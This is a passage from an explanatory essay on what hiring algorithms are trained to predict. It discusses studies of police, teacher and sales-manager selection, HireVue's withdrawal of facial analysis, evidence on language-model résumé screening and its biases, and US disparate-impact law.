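*w* is how much the uncounted part matters compared with the counted part. If *r* is 0.5, the employer gains on both parts. If *r* is −0.5 and both parts matter equally, the employer gains 0.5 overall, but it loses overall if the uncounted part matters more than twice as much as the counted part.

### Police officers and teachers

Chalfin and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence for using recorded outcomes. For the police, they predicted two kinds of harm: whether an officer was ever involved in a shooting, and whether anyone ever accused the officer of physical or verbal abuse. They did not use arrests, the target in the earlier example about rapport with the community. Their data cover 1,949 officers who joined the Philadelphia police between 1991 and 1998. The features came from application files and included past dismissals, arrests, suspended driving licences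 and lie-detector results, but not race.

The researchers trained a model on some of the officers and tested it on the rest. They calculated that if the department had replaced the 10 per cent of officers the model ranked riskiest with officers from the middle of the ranking, shootings would have fallen by 4.8 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 8.8 per cent. Replacing the 10 per cent that the department's own hiring system had ranked lowest would have made no clear difference. The results for abuse complaints were similar.

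An officer in a violent district has more occasions to shoot, so these outcomes also have the territory problem, which Chalfin and colleagues call task confounding. If the department had sent the applicants it rated highest to the hardest posts, its ranking would look worse than it was. But Philadelphia sent all new officers to the same high-crime areas, so differences in assignment should have mattered least for the most recent recruits. The model's advantage seemed no smaller for them. This check is indirect and cannot show whether residents were equally likely to complain about every officer.

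The data also had no measure of crime prevention, the most obvious omitted benefit. An officer who stops more people may prevent more crime and also have more confrontations. But an officer whom residents trust may get more help solving crimes. Chalfin and colleagues leave open which effect is stronger. They could study only people the department had hired, so their results are about replacing risky recruits with average ones. To do that, the department would probably have to raise wages to attract more applicants.

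For teachers, the outcome was value added, an estimate of how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test scores. Raw scores would give teachers credit for pupils who were already ahead. In one year of the study that supplied the data, researchers had randomly assigned teachers to classes, which allowed a check on whether the estimates reflected the teachers rather than their pupils. Few employers can assign work at random, but doing so is the most convincing way to separate workers' own contributions from the circumstances they work in.

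Using two years of records on about 700 teachers in each subject, Chalfin and colleagues predicted the teachers' value added in the third. They then simulated replacing the lowest-ranked tenth with average teachers:

| Subject | Gain from using the model | Advantage over using head teachers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| English | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The gains are in standard deviations of test scores, averaged over all pupils. They look tiny because nine in ten pupils keep their teacher. The gains are ten times as large for the pupils who get a new one. The head teachers may also have given credit for things that tests do not measure, in which case a comparison based on test scores is unfair to them.

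This model informed decisions about which teachers to keep, not whom to hire. It used the teachers' earlier results, which no employer has for an applicant who has never taught. Chalfin and colleagues report that information available at hiring only very weakly predicts who will teach well. So even if an employer has a good outcome measure, application data may not predict it.

### When the best seller becomes the manager

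Sales figures can be a good measure of how someone does their current job but a poor guide to how they would do the next one. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019), an earlier paper by the economists who studied the Nine Box ratings, used records from 131 US firms on 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers between 2005 and 2011. The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book, is the claim that organisations promote people for being good at their current job until they reach one they cannot do.

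The researchers measured a manager's quality by how much her subordinates' sales improved, after allowing for how much they usually sold and how the firm was doing that month. VoxEU's *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, a summary of the research, reports that someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 per cent more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among people who became managers, those who had sold twice as much contributed 7.5 per cent less to their team's sales.

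The way a firm chooses whom to promote can produce this pattern, even if selling well doesn't make people bad managers. Suppose a firm scores its staff from 0 to 10 for selling and for leading, and promotes everyone whose scores add up to at least 12. A seller with a 10 needs only a 2 for leading, while a seller with a 4 needs an 8. Among those promoted, the best sellers will tend to be the worst leaders, even if the two skills are unrelated in the workforce as a whole.

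Benson and colleagues therefore studied borderline cases, people who became managers when their firm was promoting many staff and probably would not have been promoted otherwise. A firm that chose managers only for their managerial ability would set the same standard for everyone, so borderline strong sellers and borderline weak sellers should manage equally well. The strong sellers managed worse, so the firms had held them to a lower standard of managerial ability. The researchers estimate that promoting people only for their managerial ability would have produced managers who were 30 per cent better by the same measure.

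The firms may have had a good reason to base promotions on sales, since the prospect of promotion encourages people to sell. Benson and colleagues found that firms put less weight on sales when managers ran large teams or when salespeople already had strong bonuses.

The number of colleagues with whom someone had shared credit for sales, which was also in the records, was a better sign of a good manager. But this number is easier to fake than revenue, because if a firm started promoting people on that basis, they could share credit with colleagues who had done nothing.

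A model trained on sales figures may be suitable for choosing salespeople, but an employer that promotes salespeople to management needs other evidence to choose its managers. If it also recruits managers from outside, it needs a separate target for hiring them.

### Did experience make insurance agents worse?

Employers can also use sales records to test their existing rules for screening applicants. In *Decision Traces*, Bin Shafiq (2026) linked the application profiles of 10,765 agents whom a large US insurer hired between 2022 and 2025 to its records of who later reached a sales threshold. Of the agents with keywords for insurance experience on their profiles, 28.0 per cent reached the threshold, compared with 33.7 per cent of those without. Agents whose profiles listed a licence were also less likely to reach it (24.9 per cent, compared with 33.1 per cent of those whose profiles did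 not). According to Bin Shafiq, the insurer's recruiters were surprised because they had required insurance experience for years.

Bin Shafiq is the founder and chief executive of the company that sold the insurer its behavioural scoring system, so he has a commercial interest in showing that keywords fail. The data are confidential, so nobody else can check his analysis. Even so, in his results his company's overall score ranked a successful agent above an unsuccessful one only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. A model using keywords and the source of the application reached 56 per cent. A personality test from another company reached 65 per cent, but on only 229 agents, in offices whose managers had chosen to use it.

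The paper's broadest claim is that none of 3,597 keywords predicted success after a correction for testing so many, while 30 predicted failure. But some of the keywords tested belonged to only five agents. About a third of all agents reached the threshold, so the chance that any five would all reach it is about 4 in 1,000. The correction requires a probability below about 14 in a million, so a keyword that rare could not pass even if all five agents who had it succeeded.

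Bin Shafiq also calculates that requiring insurance experience would have excluded 2,863 successful agents. That figure does not include the effect of the people the insurer would have hired instead. About 8,200 of the agents in his analysis lacked the keywords. If experienced agents had filled all those places and 28.0 per cent of them had succeeded, the insurer would have had about 470 fewer successful agents.

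Even that smaller loss may not be real, because the study includes only people the insurer hired. If recruiters preferred experience, the inexperienced agents they hired could be better than inexperienced applicants in general, as in Rambachan and Roth's account of bias reversal. Also, only 21 per cent of the agents had the keywords, which is odd if the insurer required experience. Either recruiters often ignored the rule, or the keywords missed much of the agents' experience.

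The sales threshold also has the attribution problem. Agents in the same office share a manager and a local market, and the analysis does not adjust for this. If offices in difficult markets hired agents with more experience, the market would make experience look harmful. The data also do not include the dates agents left, so an agent who resigned after a month looks the same as one who stayed and sold too little.

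The finding is a good reason for this insurer to question its rule, but not for other employers to avoid experienced applicants. To test the rule properly, the insurer could ignore experience when it fills some randomly chosen vacancies, much as the US Army Air Forces once ignored test scores. It could then compare agents who work in the same office.

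## Why did video-interview vendors stop analysing faces?

Some vendors use software to score recorded interviews. An applicant such as Maria reads each question on her screen and films her answer, with no interviewer present. The software's builders choose its features, which can come from her words, voice or face. They also choose the target, which can be any of the outcomes described so far, including sales, tenure and managers' ratings. The public argument about these products has mostly been about using the face as a feature, rather than about the choice of target.

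HireVue was at the centre of that argument. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its products. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that HireVue's assessments had different targets. A custom assessment predicted an outcome that the client specified, such as sales, tenure or review scores. A pre-built assessment scored applicants on eight general competencies, including adaptability and dependability. Some of these scores predicted the rating a trained reviewer would have given, and others predicted the result the applicant would have achieved in a psychometric test.

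### From the complaint to the announcement

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US non-profit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC's *In re HireVue* summarises the case. EPIC argued that HireVue deceived people by denying that it used facial recognition, since the Commission's definition of the term covers software that analyses expressions. It also called the assessments unfair because applicants could not see their scores or find out how the software had produced them. HireVue said it built models from data on clients' top performers, and EPIC warned that this choice of target could perpetuate past hiring biases. HireVue said it had done nothing illegal.

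HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff. The change applied only to new models. In December 2020, ORCAA wrote that HireVue was still removing visual features from older models as each came up for annual review, so the software may have scored some applicants' faces for months after March. HireVue announced the change on 12 January 2021, along with the audit's results.

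HireVue said it dropped facial analysis for technical reasons. In *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's website, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that software had become much better at analysing language, and that adding nonverbal data no longer improved predictions significantly. EPIC (2021) presented the decision as a response to its complaint and to public outcry. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave both reasons when he told SHRM that the visual part had come to contribute so little that "it wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". The complaint came four months before the change, which fits EPIC's account but doesn't prove it. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company under pressure can more easily give up a feature that adds little.

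Zuloaga hoped that the decision would become an industry standard. HireVue's announcement isn't evidence that other vendors followed.

### How much did the face contribute?

HireVue gave very different figures for how much its assessments relied on nonverbal data. EPIC reports that in 2019 the company said facial expressions determined 10 to 30 per cent of an applicant's score. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, quotes Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, as saying that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kahn does not say how HireVue calculated Zuloaga's figures.

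Both figures could be right, because a feature can have a noticeable weight in a score but add almost nothing to its accuracy if it repeats information from the other features. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's words and faces mostly "align closely". Suppose a score based on words correlates 0.30 with job performance, a score based on the face correlates 0.25, and the two scores correlate 0.80 with each other. The best combination gives the face a tenth of the weight it gives words, or about 9 per cent of the total. But the combined score correlates 0.3005 with performance, which is less than 0.2 per cent higher than for words alone.

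Scoring faces can harm some applicants even if it slightly improves predictions on average. Suppose Maria's answers are exactly average, but facial paralysis puts her face score three standard deviations below average. Including the face score moves her from the middle of the ranking to about the 39th percentile. An employer that interviews the top half would then reject her because of a feature that barely improves its predictions.

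### From a frown to job performance

The scientific objection to reading faces is that the same facial movement can mean many things. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and co-authors, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. A scowl may also have nothing to do with anger, as when a candidate is concentrating on a question.

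Even a correct reading of an emotion would help little in predicting how well someone works. Suppose a facial movement correlates 0.4 with what an applicant feels in the interview, that feeling correlates 0.3 with how she usually feels at work, and her usual feelings correlate 0.3 with her performance. If these are the only links between the movement and performance, the two correlate at 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.036.

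This objection is strongest against claims that software can measure "emotional intelligence", and EU law now largely bans employers from using software to infer emotions at work. It is weaker against a model that links facial movements directly to high labels without identifying an emotion. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs. Smiling might help an employee serve customers, but it might also just make a manager rate her more highly. A model trained to predict the manager's rating can't distinguish between these explanations.

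### What the auditors examined

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's pre-built assessments, for graduates and other early-career applicants. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. The auditors asked HireVue's staff, a client, an academic researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessment might fail. They concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

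HireVue (2021) quoted this conclusion in its announcement and called the audited product a "representative use case". ORCAA had written that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, and that the case was not necessarily representative of the company's business.

The audit did not cover custom assessments, so it provides no evidence about models trained on clients' sales figures, tenure or performance reviews. For the pre-built assessments, the auditors checked whether the software could predict reviewers' ratings and test scores while meeting fair-hiring standards, but not whether people with high ratings went on to do good work. They also relied on HireVue's statement that it had made the improvements it listed.

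One of those improvements shows why the choice of fairness measure matters. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of video answers for a person to score, often because they were very short, such as "I don't know". Minority candidates gave more of these short answers. HireVue began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap between groups in how often answers went to a person. But short answers may well get low scores, and ORCAA doesn't report whether the change helped or hurt the candidates who gave them.

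### A feature went, the target stayed

Removing facial analysis did not change what the models were trained to predict. Suppose Maria's call centre has a custom model trained on ratings from a manager who favours cheerful people, although they sell no more than anyone else. If the model analyses faces, it learns to give higher scores to people who smile. After facial analysis is removed, it can still favour cheerful people by giving higher scores for words such as "love" and "excited". If the people who use those words also tend to smile, mostly the same candidates will pass.

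HireVue's technical reason for the withdrawal supports this conclusion. If words already carried nearly all the information that the face provided, removing the face can't have changed most applicants' predictions much. The change is most likely to affect people whose faces and words don't align in the usual way, including some disabled applicants, and it could matter a good deal for them.

After HireVue stopped analysing faces, it still scored more than candidates' words for a time. In February 2021, Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in the scores, and that the company was checking them for bias. People also continued to judge faces. Parker told Kahn that only about 20 per cent of HireVue's customers used its predictive scores, while the rest had people review the videos.

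### Scores that copy human raters

HireVue's later research describes models that use only words. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a 2024 journal article by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, explains how the company built scores for 15 competencies. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue.

HireVue hired 30 evaluators to rate recorded answers by real job applicants. They had limited experience of rating interviews, although the article sometimes calls them experts. HireVue gave them up to two hours of introductory training and another 1 to 1.5 hours for each competency. At least two evaluators rated each answer on a five-point scale with examples of each level, and the average rating became the label. Each evaluator rated nearly 2,500 answers.

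Software then transcribed the answers and turned the text into two kinds of features. One records which words appear. The other consists of 768 numbers from a language model that takes account of context, so that "green" in "green initiative" differs from "green" in "green car". The training procedure finds the weights that minimise, in outline:

prediction error + λ × size of the weights + β × differences between groups' scores

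The λ term discourages the model from fitting chance patterns. The β term penalises gaps by gender, race or age. A larger β narrows those gaps but makes the scores match the evaluators' ratings less closely. Two psychologists compared the results for different values of β and decided how much accuracy to give up. This was a real loss only if the evaluators' ratings were right, which is Cofone's point about the accuracy of biased labels.

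The software's scores correlated 0.66 with the evaluators' average ratings. Those averages had an estimated reliability of 0.66, so correcting for their unreliability gives a correlation of 0.66/√0.66, or about 0.81, with what the evaluators agreed on. The software therefore reproduces the evaluators' ratings well, but this doesn't show that the evaluators were good judges of future employees.

The competencies may also be less distinct than they sound. Scores for different competencies had an average correlation of 0.58, and scores for communication correlated 0.74 with the rest. Liff and colleagues attribute part of this to measuring every competency with the same method. The correlations may be higher partly because HireVue first tuned the language model to predict ratings of communication, then used its output for every competency. An articulate applicant might therefore get a higher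 score for dependability than she deserves.

The face could still affect the scores through the labels. The evaluators watched videos, and although they were told to judge only the content of the answers, they may not have ignored how applicants looked. Their average ratings were very similar across the groups that HireVue compared, which is reassuring. But the company had no self-reported data on these applicants, so it used another model to estimate their gender, race and age from still images of their faces. In an earlier study, that model had been right about race 87 per cent of the time. If it mislabels 13 per cent of each of two equal-sized groups, a real gap of 0.20 standard deviations between them will look like 0.15.

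Liff and colleagues also compared the scores with measures of work at five organisations. These included a customer satisfaction survey for 259 customer service agents at a healthcare company's call centre, and a supervisor's rating, on a three-point scale after three months, for maintenance workers at a manufacturer. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.24. If scores and performance follow bell curves, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average scores would be above-average performers, compared with 50 by chance. Sackett and colleagues give an uncorrected figure of 0.32 for structured interviews, though the jobs and criteria differ. The result is evidence that the scores predict something beyond the evaluators' opinions, but it comes mostly from the company that sells them. The 0.24 is also an average over several criteria, so an employer should ask for the figure for the outcome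 it cares about.

### Can a copy beat the recruiters?

Independent evidence comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring*, the field experiment mentioned earlier, which Monash University in Australia published as a working paper in 2026. The commercial tool it tested analysed only transcripts. The researchers do not name the tool, but it is probably HireVue's, because they thank Josh Liff, the first author of the HireVue article, and describe the same combination of language model, word features and training procedure.

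The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. The tool and professional recruiters separately scored the 1,019 recorded interviews in the main sample. About a year after people applied, the researchers searched for their LinkedIn profiles and found roughly 80 per cent. About 44 per cent of the people whose profiles they found had a new job or role.

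A rise of one standard deviation in the tool's score went with a chance of a new job or role that was 7.2 percentage points higher, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When both scores were included in one calculation, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9. The plausible range for the difference between those two figures is about −1 to 12 points, so it could be due to chance. The result for people who had been unemployed could also be due to chance.

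The tool had a clearer advantage in predicting who held a senior job title. However, the researchers had not registered this outcome in advance, and some applicants may already have been senior when they applied. Software that scored only résumés also did fairly well. When all three scores were included in one calculation, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview tool's score was associated with a 6.4-point higher chance of holding a senior title, compared with 5.1 points for the résumé software's score and 0.8 for the recruiters'. None of these outcomes measures how well anyone did the job.

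The recruiters' scores correlated only about 0.08 with getting a new job or role, and the tool's about 0.14. The tool learned from averages of several people's ratings, which are less noisy than one recruiter's, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ratings of the same interviews by different recruiters correlated at 0.66, so removing all their individual error would raise the 0.08 only to about 0.10.

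How people gave the ratings may matter too. The recruiters scored all five of an applicant's answers, and their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. The researchers think the recruiters formed an early impression and stuck to it. HireVue's evaluators had rated one answer and then moved to a different applicant, so they had no earlier answer from the same applicant to influence them. If the tool is HireVue's, some of its advantage may come from this procedure, which an employer could also use with its own recruiters.

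The tool and the recruiters also favoured different people. Men were 59 per cent of those who completed the interview, but 48 per cent of the tool's top quarter and 63 per cent of the recruiters'. The impact ratio was about 0.65 against men for the tool and 0.84 against women for the recruiters. The tool also placed more Black and Hispanic applicants in its top quarter than the recruiters did. These figures combine three jobs, so they may hide differences within each job. The penalty on group differences may have contributed to the gap between the tool's choices and the recruiters', or the recruiters may have reacted to applicants' faces and voices, which the tool ignored.

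Many applicants dropped out before they could be scored. Only 40 per cent of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, while 68 per cent attended a live video interview with a person. In a comparison group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 per cent did so. Completion was 6 percentage points lower when the recorded interview required video than when it required only sound. It was 3 points lower when applicants were told that AI would assess them, but that difference could be due to chance. An employer that scores only the transcript could therefore keep more applicants by not requiring video.

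## What is the target when a language model ranks applicants?

HireVue tuned the language model in its scoring software to predict evaluators' ratings, so that model had a target. An employer can also use a language model without this tuning. A manager at Maria's call centre could paste the job advertisement and 50 applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the five best candidates. The chatbot would give reasons for its choices, even though nobody had given it any records of how past hires turned out. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general models in this way, but business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

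Developers train a general language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither step trains the model to predict the call centre's own hiring outcomes. Its standard for "the best candidate" comes from the prompt, the job advertisement and whatever it learned in training about how good candidates sound. An outsider can find a trained classifier's target by looking at the column of labels it was trained to predict, but the language model has no such column for hiring.

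The call centre could give the model a target by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. If the examples are 5,000 old applications, each marked with a recruiter's yes or no, the target becomes "shortlisted", and the model learns to reproduce the recruiters' preferences, much as a classifier would. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a study by the software vendor Eightfold, compares general language models with one that Eightfold trained specifically to match candidates with jobs. According to Castleman and colleagues, the study measures accuracy by overlap with people employers had already hired. A model trained on hiring records would have an advantage in such a test even if it didn't find better workers.

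### Standards in the prompt

Some prompts state a standard for judging applicants. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark that uses confident and hedged versions of interview answers, the model is prompted to score answers from 1 to 5 based on "clarity, relevance, and depth". Whoever wrote that prompt chose a target, just as someone building a hiring algorithm does by choosing to predict sales or tenure. But these criteria leave room for interpretation, because a hedged answer could be read as less clear or just more honest, and the model's training determines which reading it applies.

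Other prompts leave the model to decide entirely for itself what counts as a good applicant. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) told three models to act as a head of recruitment, score ten résumés out of 100 and explain how they had divided up the points. In one test, all ten résumés were identical. GPT's average score was 50.5 when the prompt contained only the job description, 76.1 when it also described a multinational company, and 77.8 when it described a startup instead. With a cut-off of 60, the same applicant would fail in the first case and pass in the other two. Claude's scores did not clearly change. The researchers requested all ten scores in a single prompt, so the scores are not independent, and some of GPT's increase may be ordinary variation between answers.

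Telling a model to ignore people's backgrounds doesn't remove the standard it learned in training. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), researchers asked a language model to act as a recruiter without speculating about who the candidates were. It still scored anonymised interview transcripts from India lower than those from the UK on all four measures. The Indian candidates may have given weaker answers, but the researchers suspect the model favours Western ways of speaking.

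### Pairs with a known better candidate

To test language models without relying on recruiters' opinions, Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified by design. They started from 186 real job advertisements and used software to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, they generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They removed one, two or three of these to make a weaker candidate, and added one, two or three of the preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. They used two language models to write the résumés, in case the models under test rated their own writing more highly.

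Nine models then compared the pairs. Each could pick a candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of pairs in which seven of them picked the better candidate, averaged over the two sets of résumés:

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 89% | 93% |
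| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 82% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% |

Llama 3.3 70B scores below 50 per cent in the first column, but 94 per cent of its errors were refusals to choose. If that share also holds for pairs one qualification apart, it was right about 94 per cent of the time when it did choose. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scores higher in that column, but it picked the worse candidate in 65 per cent of its errors, so by the same calculation it was right only about 75 per cent of the time when it chose. An employer that can pass undecided cases to a person would be better off with Llama 3.3 70B.

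These models are all more than a year old, and larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models may well score higher. But the test résumés were tidier than real ones. When the researchers adapted real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

The fairness test used pairs of résumés that were reworded copies of each other but had different signs of race and gender, such as a name or an award from an association for a particular group. The correct response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined in 98 per cent of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 per cent. Some models gave "better formatting" as the reason for a choice when the formatting was much the same. A model that always declined would get full marks on this test and none on the previous one, so the two results need to be read together.

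When made to choose, the models generally picked white men least often and women and Black candidates more often, though GPT-5 showed hardly any difference. Some earlier studies had found the opposite bias. Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for that bias, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, a developer's model update can change the standard an employer applies, even if the employer keeps the same prompt.

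In these tests, the "better" candidate is the one with more of the qualifications in the advertisement, so the advertisement is in effect the target. That is a fair minimum, since a model that can't spot a missing requirement shouldn't screen applicants. But the tests don't cover the more common dilemma, in which one applicant has the degree and the other has the experience, and they don't show who would do the job well. The advertisement may also ask for the wrong things. At Xerox, Evolv found that previous call-centre experience made no difference, but if an advertisement asks for it, the test still marks a model as correct for preferring the applicant who has it.

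### Résumés in the model's own style

A model can also favor a particular style of writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. The models based each summary on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose the stronger summary, its own or the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé or any job advertisement.

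The researchers measured the preference as the gap between the two selection rates, after adjusting for features such as length and tone. For GPT-4o the gap was 82 percentage points, which means it chose its own summary in about 91 of 100 comparable pairs. Across the five larger models, the gap ranged from 67 to 82 points. These adjustments can't account for everything that makes a summary good, so 18 people also judged some of the pairs. Three models checked against these judgements kept choosing their own versions, even where people thought the original was better. Both summaries describe the same person, so the preference can't reflect how well that person would work.

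The results were mixed when a model chose between its own writing and another model's. GPT-4o, for example, tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The models may therefore be responding partly to a polished machine style in general.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of five candidates, one with the human summary and one with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten. The model's versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60 per cent figure is a ratio of selection rates, about 2.5 of the four places went to the model's versions.

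A change to the prompt reduced the preference. The researchers told the models not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text, and added: "Focus only on the quality of the content." They also tried letting each model vote alongside two much smaller ones that showed little preference for their own writing:

| Model | Gap before | With the new prompt | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
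| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

Voting looks like the better remedy, but an employer that uses a panel should check whether it can still tell strong applicants from weak ones. Adding two voters who chose at random would halve any preference, cutting GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 41 points, but it would also halve the model's ability to pick out summaries that really are better.

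### Human and AI recruiters in Ecuador

*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) compares a language model's choices with those of working recruiters. In late 2020, 277 freelance recruiters in Quito each considered ten vacancies and referred one of two invented applicants for every vacancy. The applicants in each pair had similar education, experience and age, but usually differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants.

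The researchers later gave the same choices to GPT-4o-mini, without training it on the human decisions. They ran it as several groups of 277 "recruiters" with different instructions, and added a group that chose at random. As a benchmark, they took the majority choice in each pair among the AI recruiters that had received only the task. Everyone's score reflects how strongly they tended to agree with that benchmark, in standard deviations from the average human:

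| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI, given only the task | +1.77 |
| AI, told to imitate a particular human recruiter | +1.53 |
| AI, imitating a recruiter and seeing only what that recruiter had opened | +0.80 |
| Human recruiters | 0 |
| Random choice | −0.30 |

The first group was bound to score high, because its own votes set the benchmark. The humans were closer to random choice than to any of the AI groups, and a mixture of 89 per cent random choice and 11 per cent task-only AI best matched their scores. Limiting what the AI could read did more to make it choose like a person than giving it detailed personality profiles, which had little effect.

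Since the applicants in each pair were about equally qualified, choosing at random is arguably fair. The AI recruiters' consistency came from a shared standard that no employer had set. Either applicant has a chance with some of 277 people who choose inconsistently, but 277 copies of one model will tend to reject the same person. The applicants were invented, so the study cannot show whether people or software would have chosen better workers.

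### When recruiters' agreement is the test

Researchers often judge a language model by how closely it agrees with recruiters. In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, GPT-4 and human raters scored 736 résumés, and their scores correlated only weakly. This could mean that GPT-4 judged badly, that the people did, or that they valued different things. Treating the disagreement as the model's mistake makes the human raters' opinion the criterion. If an employer then rewrites its prompt until the model's scores match its recruiters' scores, it makes the recruiters' judgement the target, much as a builder does by training a model on interviewers' decisions.

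Recruiters' opinions of résumés may be a poor standard. *Resumes for Selection* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later job performance and turnover for 40 nurses in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. The correlations were low, at around 0.04 to 0.07, and could easily be due to chance. Giving recruiters a more structured way to assess the résumés didn't help. The samples are small, and even the larger one is compatible with a correlation of nearly 0.2. But if the true figure is 0.07, model scores that correlate 0.8 with the recruiters' ratings and contain no other useful information would correlate only about 0.06 with performance (0.8 × 0.07).

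Sood, in *RecruitBench*, a student project at Stanford, uses employers' decisions instead of ratings. It covers 1,594 candidates whom professional recruiters had put forward for 18 startup jobs, and the label is whether the company interviewed them. Sood tested GPT-5.2 with different information in the prompt. The figures give the chance that it scored an interviewed candidate above one the company had turned down:

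| Information in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Résumé and job description | 62.0% |
| The same, plus similar candidates the company had accepted | 63.0% |
| The same, plus a profile of the hiring manager | 66.0% |
| All of these | 68.5% |

The test used 470 candidates, so each figure could be off by 5 or 6 percentage points, and the first gain may be due to chance. The profile came from a conversation in which the hiring manager described what he or she wanted, so unsurprisingly it helps predict the hiring team's choices. Sood accepts that company politics and recruiters' incentives can affect who advances, so the outcome isn't an objective measure of quality.

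Combining all the jobs in one figure may also make the model look better than it is. Suppose one company interviews 50 of 100 candidates and another interviews 10 of 100. A model that gave everyone at the first company the same high score and everyone at the second the same low score would reach 74 per cent without distinguishing between any two applicants for the same job. Interview rates in RecruitBench generally vary less than this, so the effect there should be smaller.

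A more direct test would compare a general language model's ranking of applicants with how well those people later did the job. No study published by early October 2026 seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is from other uses of the technology. HireVue's scores came from software trained on ratings, and the AI in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment only conducted interviews.

An employer that hires in large numbers could run the test itself. It would score every applicant with the same prompt and model version, then compare the scores of the people it hired with their performance a year later. It would hide the scores from recruiters and managers so the scores couldn't affect hiring decisions or later performance ratings. With about 200 hires, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

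## What does the law require of the target?

US law does not normally make employers prove that a hiring algorithm finds good workers. An employer has to justify its method only if the method excludes a protected group at a substantially higher rate than others and someone brings a claim. No federal statute mentions the prediction target, but courts consider it indirectly when they decide whether the method is related to the job.

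### Three steps in a disparate-impact case

A disparate-impact claim challenges a seemingly neutral practice because it adversely affects a protected group. The US Supreme Court first recognised such claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* According to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, the company required workers in its best-paid departments to have a certain level of education or pass a test, which disproportionately excluded racial minorities. Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, now provides for such claims.

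The data-entry firm's model, which predicts hours at work, passes 46 of 100 men but only 32 of 100 women. A rejected woman who sues must first show that this particular practice causes the disparity. The impact ratio of 0.70 supports her claim. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap, and often look for a difference of about two standard deviations. The difference here is 2.03 standard deviations, so she narrowly meets that threshold.

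The statute, quoted in Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), then requires the firm to show that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The firm needs statistical evidence that the scores predict its target, hours, and an argument that hours matter in the job. A court might or might not accept the argument about idle computers.

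If the firm succeeds, the woman can still win by showing that another method would serve the firm's needs with less harm and that the firm refuses to adopt it. That method could be a model with a different target. The model that predicted the amount of data entered passed 40 men and 38 women, so the firm would have to explain why it needs to predict hours instead. But she can make this argument only if she knows what the firm's model predicts, and she may need someone to build the second model.

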